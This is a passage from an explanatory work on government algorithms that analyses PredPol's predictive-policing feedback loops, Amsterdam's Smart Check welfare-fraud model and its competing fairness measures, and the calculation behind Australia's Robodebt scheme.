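| 0 | 2 and 1 (100%) |
| 1 | 3 and 1 (67%); 2 and 2 (33%) |
| 2 | 4 and 1 (50%); 3 and 2 (33%); 2 and 3 (17%) |
| 3 | 5 and 1 (40%); 4 and 2 (30%); 3 and 3 (20%); 2 and 4 (10%) |

After three patrols, the records have only a one in five chance of showing the two districts as equal. More patrols do not correct this. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that A's share of the records eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. For counts of 2 and 1, the chance that A's final share is below x is x². A therefore has a 19% chance of ending up with more than 90% of the records and a 25% chance of ending up with less than half. The chance of a final share between 45% and 55%, which would be roughly right, is only 10%.

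Early luck matters so much because each new record counts for less than the one before. The first patrol moves A's share from 67% to either 75% or 50%. Once A has 200 of 300 records, another record moves its share by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The share also has no tendency to return to half. If A has 75% of the records, it gets 75% of the patrols and so, on average, 75% of the new records, which seem to confirm the old ones. The same is true of any other split.

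If one district has slightly more crime than the other, the outcome is more predictable but no more accurate. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of them, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets them all. When patrols are split evenly, they record on average 11 crimes in B for every 10 in A. B's share of the records therefore rises, which brings it more patrols and then more records. With rates this close, the drift is extremely slow. In this simple urn model, B's records would have to multiply about 2,000-fold for the ratio between the districts to double. In practice, chance differences in the early records would matter more. The drift can be much quicker when crime rates differ more. In a simulation based on two Oakland areas, in which old records gradually dropped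 out, the model moved within 1,000 days towards sending every patrol to one area, although that area's crime justified only 56.7% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports matched true crime and carried half the weight, B would settle at 53.6% of the patrols, barely above its proper share. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, the district with more crime would get 82% of the patrols, compared with a proper share of 75%. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that police discover themselves.

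### What the formula cannot show

An officer who asked why PredPol had listed a box could get a complete answer, such as three burglaries in two weeks, each adding a known amount to the rate. A counterfactual explanation could be just as exact, for example that the box would have dropped off the list with one fewer burglary. But both explanations cover only recorded crimes. Suppose area A has 20 recorded crimes and area B has 10. A may have twice as much crime, or the two may have equal crime while A gets twice as many patrols. The formula produces the same forecast in both cases, so nobody can tell from the formula which is true. Finding out requires information about unrecorded crime from other sources, such as logs of where officers went or surveys that ask residents about crimes they never reported.

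Because PredPol's formula was published, Lum and Isaac, and later Ensign and colleagues, could run the method themselves. They found the fault by simulating the whole cycle of forecasts, patrols and new records.

### Weighting records by the chance that police were there

Dividing each district's crime count by the chance that police were present can correct the feedback. Suppose the software sends patrols to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on the other 10, and a patrol in either district finds a crime one day in ten. The records would show nine crimes in A and one in B. The corrected counts are 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 for A and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for B, which are equal, as they should be. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since 1952.

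Ensign and colleagues use an equivalent method that discards some of the records. The more likely the software was to send police to a district, the more of the crimes discovered there the method ignores. When they simulated a year of PredPol 300 times without this correction, the division of patrols fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, it stayed around the right level, though it was still noisy. The correction changes only the data that go into the model, so a department could apply it to a system whose workings were secret.

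The correction requires a department to know where its officers went. When The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, asked police departments for logs of officers' movements, nearly all refused or said they had none. The correction also assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to the true amount. Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail if this assumption is wrong.

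Residents of different places report crime at different rates. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined PredPol's defence that it relied on victims' reports. They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which between 13% and 33% of victims in each district had gone to the police. The data included no arrests or feedback from patrols, but a model similar to PredPol's still predicted only 20% of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén, which had the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where more victims reported crimes, it predicted 126% of the correct number. One district needed 2.7 times as much true crime as Kennedy before the model marked any part of it as a hot spot.

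Akpinar and colleagues then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the true number but often picked the wrong streets, because reporting also varies within a district. A full correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. The direction of the bias also varies. Research in the United States does not show that mainly Black neighbourhoods report less crime, and in one study assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a newer method for finding areas whose records differ from those of similar areas. An auditor can use it to decide where to look, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

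Even a perfect crime map would not determine how a city should respond to crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district's share of patrols should match its share of crime, which is a policy choice. Patrols can deter crime, but they can also harm residents. The Markup cites a 2019 study which found that intensive policing of hot spots in New York lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. A city could instead spend the money on street lighting or drug treatment, which the formula does not include.

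In 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that in Indianapolis the company's software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. The team also found a way to narrow the gap with some loss of accuracy. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That argument is reasonable if the records correctly show where the victims are. But the company was also deciding whose interests should count most, and it did so without sending the study to the police departments that were its customers.

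### What happened when police used forecasts

The best evidence against the critics comes from Los Angeles. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol. Each day's map came at random from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

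Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when analysts chose the boxes with arrests on days when the algorithm did. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Of the Black, Latino and White people arrested inside the boxes, about 88% were Black or Latino on the analysts' days and 90% on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but reported crimes there rose by at least as much. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third. Total arrests across whole divisions did not rise.

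This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, but it cannot show that either was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Only about 500 arrests took place inside the boxes, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The maps alternated from day to day for less than a year in each division, so the trial could not reveal a feedback loop that builds up over several years. Two of the three researchers helped found PredPol.

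Other trials suggest that design matters. In Pittsburgh, researchers left arrests and drug offences out of their model and used selected crime reports and emergency calls. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes how they also rotated patrols so that no temporary hot spot received them more than 15% of the time. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots, and about 20,000 patrols in the trial led to four arrests. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no evidence of a reduction in crime.

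A department that gives up predictive software will still have to send its patrols somewhere, so the software also needs to be compared with older methods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's records to test PredPol's formula against ordinary hot-spot maps over 300 simulated days. PredPol was the most accurate in seven of eight scenarios, and in most of them it also treated Black and White neighbourhoods most equally. However, Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. In some scenarios the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

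The Markup obtained 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for customers in 38 American cities and counties through an unsecured server, not a disclosure rule. The most heavily targeted areas had larger shares of Black, Latino and poor residents than their cities as a whole. However, in the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day, possibly because many departments ignored the forecasts.

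That was true in Plainfield, New Jersey, where officials said they rarely used the forecasts they had bought. Patrols could therefore hardly have deterred the predicted crimes, which made the city useful for testing accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that 0.6% of the forecasts for robbery and serious assault matched a reported crime, as did 0.1% of those for burglary. These percentages are low partly because the software issued 80 forecasts a day in a city with about one such crime a day. Most forecasts would have failed to match a crime even if the software had anticipated every one. A better measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. That is still poor, and officers who know an area could probably do as well. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote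 that many of her officers thought they could already predict crime as well as the software did.

### Withdrawals and legal limits

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. Its engineers went to SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and was moving Geolitica's customers to its own similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code behind the forecasts. Predictive policing therefore continued under a different supplier, without the PredPol brand or its published formula.

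Some American cities went further and banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, did so in 2020, and Oakland followed in 2021. Others still support the idea. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes place-based forecasting as promising if police test it and add safeguards, though it acknowledges mixed results. Forecasts about people, meanwhile, now use new kinds of data. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a report by 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity to pick out drivers for local police to stop, although the drivers were not suspects in any specific crime.

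Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover maps of where crime is likely, so it would not have stopped PredPol. Yet a forecast about a street also affects the people who live on it, and the feedback in the urn model can occur without personal data.

Britain is expanding police AI while it works out the rules. In January 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry, announced £115 million for a programme called PoliceAI, according to *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, a campaign notice from Open Rights Group. The money is for all 43 forces in England and Wales and partly funds administrative tools. Liberty, a civil liberties group, objects in its petition *Demand Limits on Police AI* that police already use algorithms to predict where crime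 will happen and who will commit it. Liberty calls for independent tests before any system is used, a traceable record of each decision, and a ban on systems that prove discriminatory.

The government has accepted part of the case for oversight. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. Three weeks later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether such technologies deliver what police forces expect of them. A watchdog that could inspect only the software would miss the fault Ensign and colleagues described. The watchdog would also need patrol logs, victim surveys and the power to make a force stop using a forecast.

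## Amsterdam's explainable model for checking welfare applications

Amsterdam built a welfare algorithm with most of the safeguards that the police forecasts lacked, and still abandoned it. The model, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. The city chose an explainable design, tested it for bias before using it and corrected the bias it found. When the city tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction.

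Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay money that applicants badly need. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

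Smart Check would replace only the caseworker's first look at an application. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

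Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

total = starting value + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + … + f₁₅(feature 15)

The lender's formula gave each feature one fixed weight, so every extra year at an address added the same amount. Here each f is a curve, which can rise steeply, flatten out or turn down. The computer builds the curves by boosting, which means making many small corrections. It takes one feature, fits a tiny decision tree to the model's remaining errors, and adds a small part of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, cycling through them all thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for that feature add up to a single graph. Some versions also include a few pairs of features, each with its own chart.

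A last step turns the total into a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24. In an invented example, the starting value is −0.2, three addresses on file add 0.4, an earlier benefit claim adds 0.3, the applicant's assets subtract 0.2, and everything else cancels out. The total is 0.3 and the score is 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the applicant had only two addresses on file and these added 0.2, the score would be 0.52 and the model would not flag the application.

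The graphs are the model, so anyone who has them can reproduce every score exactly. Rudin's complaint that explanations of black boxes are only approximate therefore does not apply.

The 15 features included information on earlier benefits, income, assets, housing and the number of addresses on file. None stated an applicant's gender, nationality or age, and the city also avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The designers knew that the remaining features might still act as proxies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. For instance, the number of addresses might partly track migration, as years at an address did in the lender's formula, and the graph for the number of addresses would not show this.

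### Training on past suspicion

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. If staff had been quicker to suspect migrants, the model would learn the same bias, much as the hospital score reproduced differences in spending.

The records also covered only people the city had already decided to investigate. More than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the hospital score against blood tests, but Amsterdam had no comparable measure. Its only evidence that an application deserved investigation was the judgment of someone at the city.

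### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The analysts compared groups by what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

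The city had also run the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the analysts used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. To illustrate the standard version with round numbers, suppose the records hold 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 carry the label, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 do. The analyst wants each group to count as having 50 labelled cases. Each labelled Western case therefore counts as 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 cases, and each labelled non-Western case as 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83. Each unlabelled case counts as 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. In the adjusted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from features that stand in for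 nationality.

Analysts need to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use it. As with the correction to police records, they can do this without understanding the model, but they need a reason to think the adjusted data are closer to the truth. Reweighting would undo some of the error if caseworkers had labelled too many migrants, but it would teach the model something false if the groups really differed. The city could not tell which was true, because it had no independent evidence about the labels.

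On old data, the corrected model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared worse after the change. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

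The city had some earlier warning that the method might disappoint. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, by the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. Goedhart compared several formulas for making algorithms fairer and concluded that they do not always work as promised, and that the results depend heavily on the quality of the original data.

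### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more applicants for investigation than caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

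The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. The model had learned from records in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy, so it greatly overestimated how common problems were in real applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, even for reporters who had the model, its code and its documentation. The model's graphs stayed the same between the last day of testing and the first day of the pilot, but the applicants changed, as did the human judgements used to decide which flags were mistakes.

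Chance may also have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. With a 22% difference, it would have wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in twelve.

The city's own account is milder. *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to reconcile with the results that reporters obtained. Calling the bias analysis inconclusive is more defensible given the size of the pilot, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, likewise told reporters that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating.

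The team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city council backed him the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

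### Why fairness measures disagree

The false positive share was one of several measures the city could have used. The table compares the first model's results on five of them. The last column is a thought experiment, explained below.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, with 41% of flags waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 31.3% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
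| False positive rate: flagged, out of those who should not be | 43.9% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate: missed, out of those who should be flagged | 40.8% | 55.6% | 65.1% |

The first model treated non-Dutch applicants much worse than Dutch applicants when measured by the false positive rate. It flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 25.86% of Dutch applicants whose applications were in order. It treated Dutch applicants worse when measured by the false discovery rate, because 39.60% of its flags against them were mistakes, compared with 33.33% of its flags against non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports published both pairs of figures, and both are correct.

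They can differ because the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who have the label the model is meant to predict, "investigation-worthy". The false positive share equals (1 − p) times the false positive rate, so we can calculate p from the table. For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or about 40%, so the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives about 47%. Both figures are far above the 7% of people on benefits whom caseworkers flagged. They also depend on subjective labels, so they do not show that migrants make more errors.

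The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) gives a formula relating the measures in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which can be derived in three steps. Let FNR be the false negative rate and PPV the precision, which is the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate.

- Out of everyone in a group, the model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR).
- For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. With a precision of two-thirds, that is half a wrong flag for every right one.
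- Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who should not be flagged, gives the false positive rate, FPR.

The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first model's figures fit:

- Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 ≈ 44%
- Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 ≈ 26%

The first factor is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. Even if precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would therefore still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

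### What the theorems forbid

Chouldechova worked out the formula because of a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years.

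Chouldechova's theorem states that if two groups have different base rates, a model that makes errors cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. It can equalise any two of these measures if the third differs.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

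- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people given a score of 0.3 have the property.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Let a be the average score of people with the property and b the average score of people without it. A calibrated model's average score for a group equals the group's base rate, so

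p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

If a and b are the same for both groups, then p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if p is nearly the same for both groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to caseworkers who estimate risks in their heads.

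Press accounts of Smart Check make a stronger claim. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", and describes this as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. The first model's figures provide a counterexample. If the city had waived a random 41% of the flags against non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have fallen to 25.9%, the same as for Dutch applicants (see the last column of the table). The gap in false discovery rates would not have changed, and the gaps on the other three measures would have narrowed.

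With this change, the city would have missed 65% of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, up from 41%. It would also have had to treat people differently by nationality, which it had designed the model to avoid. These were real drawbacks, but not the one press accounts described. The theorems rule out certain combinations of exact equalities. They do not show that every improvement on one measure makes another worse, let alone that a biased model is as fair as any other.

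In practice, this particular reweighting brought the groups' false positives closer together on these data but substantially widened the gap in their false discovery rates.

### Choosing which mistakes to share equally

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure focused too much on the efficiency of the model's predictions. That criticism seems a little unfair, because when false discovery rates are equal, flags are equally reliable for every group, so an investigator has no statistical reason to take a flag on a migrant more seriously than one on a Dutch citizen.

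Another Amsterdam team built a model to help inspectors prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. On Openresearch.amsterdam, the team gives almost the same reason for its choice, that investigations burden people and should happen only when necessary. But it chose to equalise the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who have done nothing wrong.

The two measures can conflict. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, suppose Smart Check had wrongly flagged exactly 13.7% of each group. The welfare team would call this result fair, because the city's chosen measure would show perfect equality. But a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications in order. Among applicants whose applications were in order, about 34% of non-Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants, so the rental team's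 measure would show a bias against migrants.

The teams also had to decide how large a gap to accept. The rental team accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The 22% gap between women and men in the Smart Check pilot would have fallen within those limits, although the rental team applied them to a different measure.

The model doesn't show any of these choices. Its fifteen graphs show how an application gets its score, and they would be the same whether the city cared about the false positive share, the false positive rate or neither. Two officials could agree on everything the graphs show and still disagree about whether a migrant with a correct application has grounds for complaint. Openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for people who build the city's models, advises them to ask stakeholders, "Which types of mistakes are you more willing to make?" The answer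 depends on how an investigation affects a family, the consequences of an undetected error, and which groups the city has treated badly before.

### Objections to the project itself

In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, and explained the model's purpose, data and bias tests. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. "Everyone was against it," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control.

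The 3% figure is not fully conclusive, because Smart Check looked for any application that needed investigation, including those with innocent mistakes. But the council objected to profiling applicants at all, so a fairer or more accurate model would not have resolved its objection. De Koning thought the council would never have approved, and attributed this to emotion and fear of another scandal. Its members had reason for that fear, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

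The city removed some features the council had criticised, including age, and went ahead. Elected politicians had even less influence. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in March 2023, after years of development and in the month the city had set for the pilot. She thought the city council was being informed rather than consulted. She wanted it to debate what counts as justified profiling, and said of such questions, "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox".

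In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk does not discuss Amsterdam, but asks which kinds of explanation give citizens power over a government's algorithms. She argues that counterfactual explanations help individuals get what they want, but also let the state steer their private lives. If a child-protection system tells parents what to change to keep their child, they have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice makes sense. Disclosing how a model works gives power to unelected experts, because most people need help interpreting the details. Those experts often come from the companies that build such systems.

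Pamuk wants officials to publicly defend the system as a whole by explaining why it pursues a particular target, how well its training served that target, and who gains and loses from it. For example, the government explained that it wanted the English exam algorithm to limit grade inflation and keep each school close to its past results. Once people could connect those aims to the students who lost out, they knew what to protest against and whom to hold responsible, and two senior officials resigned.

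Pamuk contrasts this with a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk to children reported to the authorities. The county published its methods and much of its data, and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased. According to Pamuk, county officials never defended the tool's aims and trade-offs in a forum that reached the families most affected.

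Amsterdam's experience supports much of this. The important decisions were whether to profile applicants, which mistakes to equalise and how many needless investigations to accept, and the elected council debated them only when the project was nearly over. But Pamuk may underrate what ordinary people can do with technical information. Once staff had clearly explained the features, the members of the Participation Council, who were not data scientists, picked out year of birth and argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. They could do this because the model had a short list of meaningful features.

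### What openness achieved

Defenders of the city can fairly argue that openness worked. Amsterdam found the bias in its own model, published its plans in the national register and ended the pilot within months. When reporters asked for the code and documents, the city sent them at once. In earlier investigations, such material had taken months or years to get, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. European privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

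This arrangement required the reporters to trust the city, which could have sent false figures. They saw no sign that it had, though some results did not match exactly when staff reran the analysis. The reporters confirmed the biases the city had reported and found the bias against parents, which the city had not tested for. Other governments did far less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model.

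Most of this success came from openness about results. As with the hospital score, finding the bias required comparing groups, not reading the model. The model's readability made it easier to question individual features and remove some before the trial. But it did not reveal the bias in the first version, or show that the bias would reverse or why it did.

Whatever these tests showed, Groot Wassink had to decide whether to stop the pilot. He had political reasons to stop it, since he expected other parties to criticise him if he carried on. The city had also treated the trial as an experiment that might fail, and the team knew it would lose the project if it could not correct the bias. A council that had already signed a long contract or dismissed its caseworkers might have explained away the same results more readily.

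The checks were still unfair after the city stopped the model, because it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that de Zwart's worries about hidden biases apply equally to people. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said her group had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

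De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. Rotterdam also looked for a better model but concluded that it could not currently develop one that fitted its policy, according to the Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by public bodies and asked them to stop using it immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*, in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur).

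The national benefits office has been slower to respond to criticism. Since 2022 it has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large sums of childcare benefit, so it can offer them help. In May 2025 the Dutch court of audit reported serious flaws, including a risk that fraud investigators could use what parents told their helpers. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

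## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal: harm from simple rules

Australia's Robodebt scheme used only one division, compared with the fifteen graphs in Amsterdam's model. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used the scheme to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. In the Netherlands, a statistical model helped choose which parents officials checked for childcare benefit fraud, but a simple rule about repayment caused much of the harm.

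### Dividing a year's income by 26

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every two weeks, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The tax office's figures usually cover a much longer period. Robodebt compared the two, in steps that the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out. It began by spreading a year's income evenly:

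assumed income per fortnight = yearly income in the tax records ÷ 26

If a person's averaged fortnightly income exceeded what they had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the Robodebt system inferred that they had under-reported their earnings and been overpaid.

Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and claims no benefits. Her shifts then stop, and for the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

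| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

The system would claim 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 from her, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for those with irregular work, who are also likely to move on and off benefits. The error tends to count against them, because people claim benefits when they are earning least, and the yearly average usually overstates their income in those fortnights. An expert who advised the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic and tax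 years do not coincide.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the federal judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each.

### Letters that left recipients to disprove the debt

Robodebt was easy to explain. An official could have described this calculation to the casual worker in two sentences, and she would have known what was wrong with it. But the department's letters did not say why or how a debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. For some periods they did not give a phone number.

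The first letter told recipients that the tax office's figures differed from theirs, and gave them a deadline to confirm or update their income. If they sent no information, or too little, the system treated their income as if they had earned it in equal fortnightly amounts. Some debts went back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips and bank statements that were several years old, which Murphy found was often very difficult. The government could take unpaid debts from tax refunds and bank accounts, and it used private debt collectors.

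Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. The government had no evidence that the casual worker had earned anything in the fortnights when she drew benefits, but it treated her failure to reply as proof of the debt.

### What officials knew, and when

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, set out the idea in June 2014 in a document that mentioned no legal obstacle. Later that year, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, consulted its lawyers. They warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The department's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

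*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's findings on what happened to this advice. In February 2015 a briefing told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop it. By early March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission concluded that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal position had reversed.

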